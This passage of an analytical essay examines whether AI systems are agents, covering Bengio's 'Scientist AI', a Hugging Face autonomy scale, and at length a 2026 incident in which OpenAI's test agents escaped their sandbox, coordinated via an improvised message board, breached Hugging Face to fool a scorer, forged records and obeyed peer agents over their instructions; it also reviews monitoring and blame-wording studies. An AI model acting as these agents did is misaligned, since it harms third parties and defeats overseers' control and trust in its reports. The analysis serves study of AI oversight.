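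R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors that do equally well on the training objective, before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but measure neither. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together, or some very large errors, and a random predictor would hardly ever produce them. They expect C to be small because training never rewards anything that happens after people use the system. The argument for R seems more convincing, because C could be large even if nobody rewarded harm, if something that helps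 a predictor score well also makes it dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest what that something might be. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book, says that as AIs "are trained to be more effective, they tend to get more driven". Its evidence comes from models working on tasks, so it doesn't establish that a system trained only to predict would also become more driven. But if planning turned out to be useful for prediction, C might be much larger than LawZero hopes. Both sides can state this disagreement about what training produces without using the word "agent".

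LawZero's announcement of the result said that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The paper makes a narrower claim, with a guarantee that doesn't cover mistakes from a lack of data, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor.

### Software and people that act on the answers

An agent would be easy to build on top of a Scientist AI. A program could ask it what someone with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The program supplies the goal, the memory and the means to act, and the predictor supplies the intelligence, so together they have all three pillars of agency. Bengio and colleagues described this possibility in their first paper and suggested that a second copy of the Scientist AI could check each answer before releasing it. That would help with a careless user, but an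 army that obtained the predictor could leave out the check. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures won't be enough and that laws and treaties will also be needed.

*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, argues that a tool may even recommend being turned into an agent. The best plan for achieving a goal makes good use of every available resource, and the most powerful one may be the AI itself. The Scientist AI is supposed to estimate how well a plan would work, without wanting anyone to adopt it. But its honest estimate could still be that the plan would work much better if the AI ran it, and the user might agree. *LLMs as a planning overhang* adds that good planners without agency would speed up the agents that people eventually attach to them.

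Ordinary users can cause harm without writing any software, just by relying on a system's answers. Google Maps doesn't control any cars, but Gwern points out that so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Drivers also lose practice at navigating, so they get worse at noticing a bad route. A Scientist AI could forecast some of these effects and withhold an answer that was likely to cause harm. It is harder to see what threshold for withholding answers would protect a health ministry whose staff had gradually stopped thinking about malaria for themselves.

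### A line drawn by human control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, make a similar-sounding recommendation for different reasons. They observe that philosophers usually tie agency to mental states such as beliefs and desires, and that AI systems are not known to have any, which suggests they lack genuine agency. They set that question aside and ask how much control a person gives up.

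| Level | What the model decides | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The human |
| Router | Which path the program takes | The human decides how things are done, the system when |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | The human decides what can be done, the system how |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and whether to continue | The human decides what functions exist, the system which to use, when and how |
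| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and earlier research and concluded that the risks to people rise with each level in the table, partly because one error leads to others when nobody steps in. They oppose the last level, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Because of that qualifier, a programming assistant that writes and runs new code inside a sealed test environment may not fall under the ban, even though it fits the table's description of a fully autonomous agent.

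Mitchell and colleagues' position shows that someone can doubt that AI systems are agents and still want strict limits on them. It also differs from Bengio's in practice. A chatbot that only prints text has the lowest level of autonomy in Mitchell's table, even if its training has taught it to flatter people so that they come back, and Bengio would want to change that training. A Scientist AI might meet all of Bengio's requirements and then be built into a program that writes and runs whatever code the Scientist AI rates most likely to make money. Mitchell and colleagues would object to that program even if the Scientist AI had no stake in the outcome, because nobody could stop the program.

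## The Hugging Face breach, described as rogue agents and as tools under instruction

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, the company whose researchers had argued against building fully autonomous agents. Some people called the agents rogue. Others, including the head of an American regulator, objected to such language and said AI agents are tools that do what people tell them.

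### What happened

OpenAI summarised its own findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a separate account, based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

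The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each one received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to break in and fetch a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. Under the instructions, an agent was to use only the specified flaw and would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them.

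Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that for 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw doesn't provide a way in. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared software store, and it asked them for ideas. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. But of the 533 active on it as the attack spread, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

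Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues about it on Hugging Face, which hosts records of AI test runs. (Words such as "concluded" and "hoped" take the intentional stance, and are shorthand for what the agents wrote and did.) Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. Wijk and colleagues infer that the main motive was to understand the scorer, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online.

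OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

The transcripts that investigators later read don't support the heading of an early account in *Fortune (2026)*, which claimed that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so they should continue. A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

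Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July, it announced that it had contained an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin and had reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then, the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own network, where a security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day and announced its part in the attack on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had acted without malicious intent.

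OpenAI could have found out much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Agents had built an earlier message board in May, and an internal team saw one of them using it later that month. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but said there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

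The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI agreed its scope with the three investigators and could remove confidential information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had far more material than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read much of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. The counts of motives are therefore rough, but the agents' own words and the order of events are more reliable.

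### The rival descriptions

The word "rogue" came partly from other companies caught up in the attack. The agents reached Hugging Face through a system that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, had left open to the internet. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that "the rogue agent" had used it. Willison files the case under "accidental cyberattacks", which suggests neither a rebellion nor an order. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed" and called the incident a warning shot for the world.

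Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. He rejects such language. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that on 25 September he promised to resist "this anthropomorphising of these tools". He said AI companies had announced that their systems broke loose, but audit trails later showed that the systems had been following instructions. He argued that when a tool does what somebody tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

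Townhall (2026), a conservative news site that supports Ferguson's position, quotes him at greater length. He was answering a question about a different incident, in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. He described a joke about a man who tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it reports that it has. He added that someone who wields a hammer ought to suffer the consequences.

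The journalist Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that "rogue" implies an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, and that OpenAI doesn't seem to have prohibited its agents from hacking. He is writing mainly about the Australian incident and similar ones involving American government websites. His claim doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, where the agents had instructions to use one flaw in one program and OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet.

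Another description draws on the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer plays a simulated nuclear war and tries to launch real missiles to win. On this view, the breach is easy to explain, because any capable system with a fixed objective and no limits will behave like this, even if it has no desires, isn't rebelling, and nobody ordered the harm.

The comparison explains why agents with such a modest goal did so much damage, but it is misleading in two respects. The agents had limits, and wrote about them, though OpenAI failed to enforce them. Their behaviour also wasn't inevitable. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack computer infrastructure while taking ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The objective was the same in both conditions.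 The film's computer also shows better judgment than many of the agents did, because it stops once it learns that nobody can win.

### The argument that the agents had no ends of their own

An essay in *Social Europe* makes the most careful case that the AI systems in the breach were not agents. It uses "agency" in the own-goals sense and applies a test its author had proposed in an earlier paper, which asks whether a system could refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. After applying the test to the breach, the essay concludes that even the most advanced AI systems fail it.

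The argument starts from the agents' devotion to their tasks, at least 30% of which were impossible and so, in the author's view, absurd. The author argues that real agents would have questioned these tasks, probably refused them, and turned to goals of their own. They would have tried to break out of the sandbox to be free, whereas these systems broke out to do better on a test.

The essay considers the objection that people also carry out absurd or harmful orders. The author replies that the ability to refuse is what matters. A person who obeys a bad order has to overcome something, such as their judgement, values or discomfort, which is why others hold them responsible. The agents had nothing to overcome because they had no ends that an assigned goal could conflict with.

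Two features of the breach seem to count against this conclusion. First, some agents gave up their own runs to get information for the others, and called it sacrifice. The essay replies that such systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves, that OpenAI had trained these models to cooperate, and that their talk of sacrifice reflects the human-sounding language their designers gave them. Second, some agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical. The essay points out that the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, and attributes this to randomness in the systems rather than to principle.

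None of this leads the author to think that the agents were safe. The essay compares them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys humanity to make more of them. It describes such systems as extremely dangerous instruments and calls for urgent controls. It also concludes that responsibility must lie with the people who set the goals and the conditions in which the systems run. (It overstates the attack by saying that about 1,200 agents joined it, which is the number on the message board, and says that the discovery was largely accidental, though a security alert led to it.)

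### Whether the refusal test works

The claim that the agents stuck to their assigned goals is a factual one, and it is only partly true. Each agent's task was to capture its own flag. But Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that had much of its computing budget left when others urged it to end its run early, as an experiment that might reveal how the scorer worked. It objected that this would forfeit its own chance of success, then reasoned that its chance was perhaps near zero anyway and agreed. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and were gathering access and passwords for the group.

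The essay may be right that the wider aim came from training in cooperation, but the agents would still have been pursuing something that nobody had assigned to them. Whether to call that aim "their own" is mostly a question about words, but how far it had spread is a factual question that matters for safety. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to go on once its task is hopeless, while one working for the group still has other work to do.

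An agent's readiness to end its run is also evidence against a strong drive to survive, so the essay's author and the Google DeepMind researchers who studied shutdown would probably agree on this point. But the agent that first proposed the scorer experiments was less willing to sacrifice its run. It later cancelled its own experiment because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

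It is hard to see how any AI system could pass the refusal test. If every agent had joined the attack, this would have shown that they couldn't refuse. Some did refuse, and the essay attributes this to chance. If all of them had refused, a critic could have attributed it to training. People are inconsistent too. A nurse who refuses a dangerous order one day but gives in to one at the end of a long shift may still have principles.

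A better version of the test would measure what the refusals depend on. Researchers could take the moment when an agent finds a stolen password and rerun it several hundred times. In half the runs, the password would appear to belong to a real company, and in the other half to a practice copy that nobody uses. Random variation alone should produce refusals about equally often in both halves, so a much higher rate when a real company was at risk would show that the system was responding to the harm. That wouldn't prove that the system had originated its values, but children don't originate the rule against stealing either.

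The claim that the agents had nothing to overcome is harder to test. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. In a person, this would look like giving in to pressure. The essay's author could reply that the hesitation was only text and may not reflect what produced the agent's actions.

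If the author means that the system *felt* no conflict, this may be one of Chalmers's bedrock disagreements about consciousness, which no rewording can settle. Engineers can work on the agent's behavior without settling it. The agent paused because of something in the first message and continued because of something in the second, and OpenAI now wants to train its models to distrust orders from peers with no authority to give them.

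### Sub-goals and human aims

There is also a more philosophical argument for the same position. Getting into Hugging Face was a sub-goal, something the agents pursued for the sake of something else. One could argue that a sub-goal has no meaning apart from the human aim it serves, and that the agents therefore did not originate this one, even though no human gave it to them. Without the test that people had set, the agents would have had no reason to look for the scorer or to try to get into Hugging Face.

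This is a stronger argument than the refusal test, because it doesn't depend on how often the agents refused. It also fits much of the evidence. The agents kept going for days after they had found the right flags, apparently because they believed the flags weren't enough. If someone had shown them that the scorer accepted any correct flag, many would probably have had no further use for Hugging Face.

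But "the human aim" could mean either the task OpenAI set, which was to capture flags by a particular route, or its purpose, which was to learn how good its models were at hacking. Fooling the scorer would have served the goal of getting a passing grade but ruined the measurement. So the sub-goals did depend on something people had set up, but they worked against what those people were trying to do, which is enough to make them dangerous, whoever gave them their meaning.

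The argument also leaves open whether a sub-goal can outlast its purpose. Some people who save for retirement keep hoarding long after they have enough. Similarly, an agent that has learned that passwords are useful might keep collecting them when its task no longer requires any. The model in the maze that picked up a useless key did something like this on a tiny scale. Researchers can test for this by removing the original aim and checking whether the behaviour stops, which would be more useful than assuming from the start that the behaviour has no meaning.

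### In what sense the agents were "instructed"

If the parties had to describe the breach without the words "rogue", "tool", "agent" and "autonomous", they would agree about a good deal. They would agree that people chose the tasks, built the sandbox and decided which safeguards to leave off, and that the systems chose many of the steps themselves. They would also agree that what the systems did was dangerous and that somebody needs to stop it from happening again. None of the parties proposes to punish the software, and none claims that the systems wanted to attack Hugging Face before they were given the test.

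They still seem to disagree about instructions. Ferguson says that the systems "were instructed to go do things and they did it", while OpenAI says that no human directed the dangerous actions. Let instructed₁ mean "told specifically to do that thing", and let instructed₂ mean "given a task and did that thing while carrying it out".

Nobody denies that the agents were instructed in the sense that they broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a task they had been given. But if the published accounts are right, they weren't told to break into Hugging Face. The two senses are easy to confuse here because the agents were told to hack something. Similarly, a locksmith hired to test the front door of number 12 hasn't been told to open number 14, even if he only goes in to look for a tool that would help with the job.

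If Ferguson meant instructed₂, then he and OpenAI were talking past each other. If he meant instructed₁, and meant it to cover Hugging Face, then they disagree about the facts, and the evidence is against him. His joke about the man and the computer suggests he meant instructed₁. But he was answering a question about Australia, spoke only of "a lot of these circumstances", and didn't identify the audit trails he had in mind in the remarks quoted. So it isn't clear that he was making any claim about Hugging Face.

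Some of the agents also took orders from one another. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 25 of the 100 that joined the attack at its peak gave a direct assignment or a division of labour as one of their reasons. An audit trail for one of these agents could truthfully record that it was instructed to attack Hugging Face and obeyed, even though the instruction came from another agent and not from a person. Wijk and colleagues mention a researcher's suggestion that the agents obeyed because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in other settings, but didn't investigate it.

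The kind of instruction a person gave matters. Ordering a break-in is different from carelessly failing to prevent one, and hacking laws that require intent may treat the two very differently.

### Autonomous in the description, controllable in the rules

The philosopher and linguist Poibeau argues in *The Wrong Question?* that people describe AI systems as autonomous agents while governing them as artefacts that will always remain under control. Both sides of this argument tend to overlook this structural contradiction, which he thinks deserves more direct attention than the question of whether AI systems are conscious.

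The two halves don't have to conflict, because an AI agent, in the product sense, can choose its own steps while a person keeps the power to stop it. They conflict when the people in charge take that power for granted. OpenAI gave its agents large budgets and hard problems to see how far they could get by themselves, and relied on a sandbox that turned out to be escapable. In late June, its staff saw what one group of agents was doing and let the run continue.

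In *The Indian Express*, Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, accuses companies of switching between the two descriptions when it suits them. She says that after a spectacular public failure, they call the system autonomous and surprising and present themselves as its worried guardians, while after a mundane failure they call it a mere tool that a customer misused. In her account, both descriptions shift responsibility away from the company.

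Poibeau's point is about how institutions treat these systems and Molnar's is about motives, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other. In its account of the breach, OpenAI describes actions that no human directed, which gives Molnar some support. But OpenAI also says that the incident should never have occurred, and lists safeguards it had failed to apply. Psychologists can study separately, by experiment, whether a word like "rogue" leads readers to blame the company less.

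### Whether the descriptions support the remedies

The proposed remedies are broadly to limit what agents can access and watch them more closely, to train them differently, or to develop more capable models more slowly. OpenAI says it is doing all three. It is building stronger sandboxes and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in training and tests where they use tools. It wants to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. It also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

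Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have long been sceptical of claims that AI will escape human control, argue for both better training and stronger safeguards. According to *The Indian Express*, the breaches led them to revise some of their views, because companies had neglected basic controls and agents had become better at exploiting weak ones. But they don't think people are losing control of AI. In their view, the agents were still trying to complete tasks they had been given, people could still intervene, and there was little evidence that the agents had persistent goals of their own. On this view, slowing down the most advanced work would make much more sense if agents began to defeat serious attempts to control them.

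People who call the agents rogue often want development to slow down. Other possible remedies are to contain agents more securely or to train them to behave better, and calling them rogue doesn't help decide among the three. The choice depends on whether better containment would work, and the breach provides evidence on both sides. The agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about, which suggests that a company can't simply list the weak points and fix them in advance. But OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitor on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

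That estimate may be generous. OpenAI says it used the investigation's findings to improve its monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, and a monitor will naturally do well against an attack its designers have already studied. Staff also have to act on an alarm, which they didn't do in June. Still, this breach is better evidence for switching on existing controls than for the claim that no controls can work. Slower development could also help by giving a company time to install them, and OpenAI says it used its pause partly for this.

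Ferguson also calls the agents tools, but concludes that developers should be liable for what they do. He suggested that existing law could be enough, including the FTC's power to act against companies that don't disclose data breaches. Liability is a sensible proposal, but his argument for it is weaker than it looks. If developers are responsible *because* their tools did what they were told, they have an excuse when the tools do something else. OpenAI told its agents to use only the specified flaw, so Ferguson's reasoning, taken literally, would excuse the company for the attack on Hugging Face.

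Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem. They would hold companies responsible for harm that their agents cause, including during internal testing, even if nobody intended it. They argue that liability for failing to follow basic safety rules would give companies a reason to invest in control. Someone who thinks the agents had goals of their own could accept all of this, just as someone who thinks a bull has a mind can still hold the farmer responsible for fencing it in.

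The *Social Europe* essay warns that if people attribute real agency to AI systems, they may come to see the systems as responsible in place of their makers. That may be a real danger, but attributing agency to a system doesn't logically require excusing its makers. A delivery driver is an agent in every sense, and his employer may still have to pay when he damages somebody's wall. So the essay could drop its claim about agency and keep its conclusion about who should answer for the breach.

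Higgins's easy solution was to forbid hacking and tell the agents to find information without getting into private servers. Clear rules are easy to write, and they may well help in ordinary research tasks. They weren't enough in this case, because some agents recognised that they were going beyond their instructions and carried on. The *WarGames* comparison is also right about the need for limits, but it leaves out the differences between writing a limit down, training a system to respect it, and building a barrier that the system can't cross. OpenAI had written limits down, and the barrier it built failed.

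The supporters of these remedies disagree mostly about what will happen. Some expect agents rewarded for stopping at a broken task to stop in new situations as well, while others expect them to learn to stop only where somebody is checking. Some think monitors will keep up with more capable models, and others think the models will learn to hide what they are doing. In July, the agents put a great deal of effort into falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained small successful forgeries. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were almost always trying to deceive the scorer and rarely tried to avoid detection by people.

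## Experiments on how wording shifts blame

Critics of phrases such as "rogue agent" say these phrases excuse companies from blame. If so, people who read that an AI system did something should blame the company less than people who read the same facts worded differently. Psychologists can test this by randomly assigning people to read different wordings, though the best-known experiment of this kind was not about AI.

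### The napkin and the candle

In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 students at Stanford University a story in which a Mrs Smith accidentally starts a fire as she gets up from dinner in a restaurant. About half of them read that she "had ignited the napkin" and "toppled the candle". The others read that "the napkin had ignited" and "the candle toppled". On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated her blame at 4.83 on average, and the second at 4.01. The first group wanted her to pay $935 of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, and the second $689. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

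In a second experiment, 179 students also learned how an independent panel had rated Mrs Smith's blame. Those who read that she had done it still wanted her to pay $153 more on average. But the panel's rating mattered much more than the wording. Students wanted her to pay $426 when the panel rated her blame low and $974 when it rated it high.

The third experiment used an event that most of the 589 participants already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. People who read that he "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, and people who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30%. Watching a video didn't remove the difference. The people who blamed him less mostly blamed chance instead. The wording didn't detectably change how much people blamed Jackson, or the fine they thought the broadcaster, CBS, should pay.

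Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić repeated the first two experiments in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (2022). They got the original results with American adults, but with Croatian students they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. Posavec tested 13 new accident stories on 462 young Croatian speakers in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (2023), a master's thesis from the University of Zagreb. Wording affected blame in four stories and punishment in none. Either the effect is weaker in Croatian or it depends a lot on the story, and running all 13 stories in English would help show which.

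Evidence from real disputes is harder to interpret. In records from London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913, 76% of cases containing "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 70% of those containing "it broke". As Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge, people may have said "broke it" more often when the defendant was more clearly guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports this explanation, as it found that people who thought some damage was intentional were also more likely to describe somebody as doing it. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee found links between wording and blame in over 22,000 accounts that people had posted for others to judge, but the same problem affects these findings.

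### An AI artist or an artist's tool

The restaurant experiment compares a person who does something with an event that just happens. "The AI did it" fits neither description, because it names a doer that isn't human.

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500 and said that an artificial intelligence had created it. The French art collective that produced the picture kept the money, although it seems to have relied on code by a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) wrote two versions of a story based on this case for *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*. One described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist acting independently. About 320 people took part, judging by the reported statistics.

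Readers of the second version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had developed it, and less to the human artist. When they divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, they also gave the technologist a larger share and the artist a smaller one. The reported statistics imply differences of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations for responsibility and 0.5 to 0.6 for money.

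This complicates the critics' claim. The artist in the story is like someone who uses an AI product, and the technologist is more like the company that makes it. So a firm that uses another company's AI might be blamed less if it says the AI did it, while the company that built the AI might be blamed more. OpenAI both built the agents that attacked Hugging Face and ran the test, so we can't tell from these results whether such wording would raise or lower the blame it gets.

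The two versions also differed in what the AI did. One portrayed a system that took actions of its own, and Epstein and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of this behaviour from the effect of the human-like language. If readers believed that the AI had made more of the choices, they had a reason unrelated to wording to give the artist less credit.

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment with 1,802 participants in four countries, people gave users more credit for good writing from a language model if it had been adapted to the users' own earlier work. But the adaptation didn't significantly change the blame for harmful writing, with a partial exception in China.

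### A test that changed only the language

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the words. In the main part of the experiment, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was for several harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

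When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on the ranking of any of the three parties. For language models alone, the evidence still favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

These results count against the idea that a few pages of human-like language make people excuse companies in general. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a headline on a particular accident, because only the background reading differed between the groups. Rankings are also a coarse measure, because someone who goes from blaming the developer almost entirely to blaming it slightly more than the AI will give the same ranking both times.

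Hou and colleagues had another 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, to check that one session of reading could change opinions at all. The warnings made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But their rankings of the user and the developer changed little or not at all, so this check doesn't show that the rankings would have reflected a modest shift in blame.

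Researchers studying self-driving cars have mostly varied the car rather than its description. Epstein and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment in which giving a self-driving car a name and a human voice increased people's trust in it and affected whom they held responsible for its mistakes. In another study they cite, people thought it was more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, because they held the car responsible.

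### Blame for the machine and blame for the company

The total amount of blame people assign can vary. They can blame a reckless driver severely without blaming the firm that hired him any less. Similarly, someone who learns that an AI agent chose a target by itself may blame the company more for leaving the agent unsupervised.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) had participants rate each party separately. In one comparison, average blame for the AI was 49 in one condition and 68 in the other. The higher blame for the AI didn't come with lower blame for the developer, which averaged 78 and 82, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding a developer to the story reduced average blame for the human involved from 50 to 36 but didn't affect blame for the AI.

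The answer may change when people have to divide a fixed total, as jurors do with percentages of fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving AI, including one in which a system deleted a business's files. At first, participants could divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% of them gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

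Three participants started with identical figures in a case about a leaked manuscript and ended up with very different ones:

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First participant, afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second participant, afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third participant, afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

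The first moved all of the AI's share of the blame to the company. The second kept the proportions among the other three parties the same. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user. If we allow for people who, like the second participant, only scaled up the remaining shares, this happened in 26 of 95 cases. There was no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some of this movement may just be people changing their minds. But it shows how a company could benefit when people blame its machine and somebody then has to pay.

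One participant reasoned the way critics fear, giving the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the files and saying that the company deserved no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another, who gave the AI 35%, pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording, but they asked participants how much they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan, control themselves and feel. Those who attributed more of a mind to these systems were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the cases (the correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero). In an earlier study by Epstein and colleagues, by contrast, people who saw the art-making system itself as more human-like held it more responsible. Opinions about AI in general may matter less than the impression a particular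 system makes. Even so, removing human-like words from news reports probably wouldn't stop many people from blaming the machine.

### Juries, regulators and journalists

People in these experiments read a short account once, whereas jurors hear two sides, each with its own wording, and then discuss the evidence with one another. The Super Bowl experiment suggests that wording can still matter when people have seen what happened, but the video lasted six seconds and left little in dispute. In most trials, evidence about what each party did probably matters more than the choice of verbs, as the panel's rating mattered more in the restaurant case.

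In 2008, a California ballot measure was titled "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry", and opponents of this wording challenged it in court. According to Fausey and Boroditsky, the judge replied that there is "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". Their own results suggest that the judge was too confident.

None of these experiments tested regulators, who resemble the participants even less than jurors do. Regulators have months to investigate and access to technical reports, and the laws they apply may assign liability regardless of what anyone calls the system.

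For journalists, the experiments are evidence about how readers react to wording, not about how reporters choose it. The closest parallel may be news coverage of road accidents. In two analyses that Posavec describes, American reports on crashes that killed pedestrians and cyclists often didn't mention the driver, or mentioned only the vehicle. A later experiment found that changing such reports could lead readers to blame drivers more and choose harsher penalties, but it changed several features of the text at once. "The vehicle struck a cyclist" is similar to "the agent deleted the files", since both name a machine where the reporter could have named a person or a company.

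### Whether to change the words

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that calling AI systems agents "diverts from the actually responsible organizations", which build or buy the systems for their own purposes. He would replace "autonomous driving" with "automated driving". Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, add that companies have an incentive to convince the public that their models are agents, since this can shift blame away from the companies. They regard agency as something people attribute to others in particular social settings, not a property that systems have in degrees, and cite a study in which some users of a chatbot saw it as an agent and others didn't.

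Companies have this kind of incentive only if the wording has the desired effect, or at least if they believe it does. The evidence for such an effect is mixed so far. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that also warns of companies blaming their "agents", acknowledges that researchers still need controlled and long-term studies of how such language affects people.

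Dai's argument in *Beyond Personhood* (2024) doesn't depend on readers' reactions. Dai accepts "agent" as technical shorthand but objects to assessing an AI system's ethics as if the system were a person. Researchers do this when, for example, they ask a language model whether to drop a cinderblock on a teenager's head to prevent an explosion. A poor answer then looks like a defect to fix in the model. Dai proposes treating the system as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims decided what to build, and asking whether that process was legitimate and its result correct.

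Dai borrows three conditions for moral responsibility from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. Dai's main doubt is whether AI systems have this control. This objection was stronger in April 2024 than it is now, because the agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face seem to have had some control over whether they took part. But even if a system met all three conditions, Dai's questions about the people who decided to build and use it would still need answers.

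Rehak's argument relies partly on the factual claim that AI systems lack any internal representation of their situation. Researchers recovered a rough map from a language model in a maze, which counts against that claim. His point about who builds and buys the systems doesn't depend on the claim and would be stronger without it.

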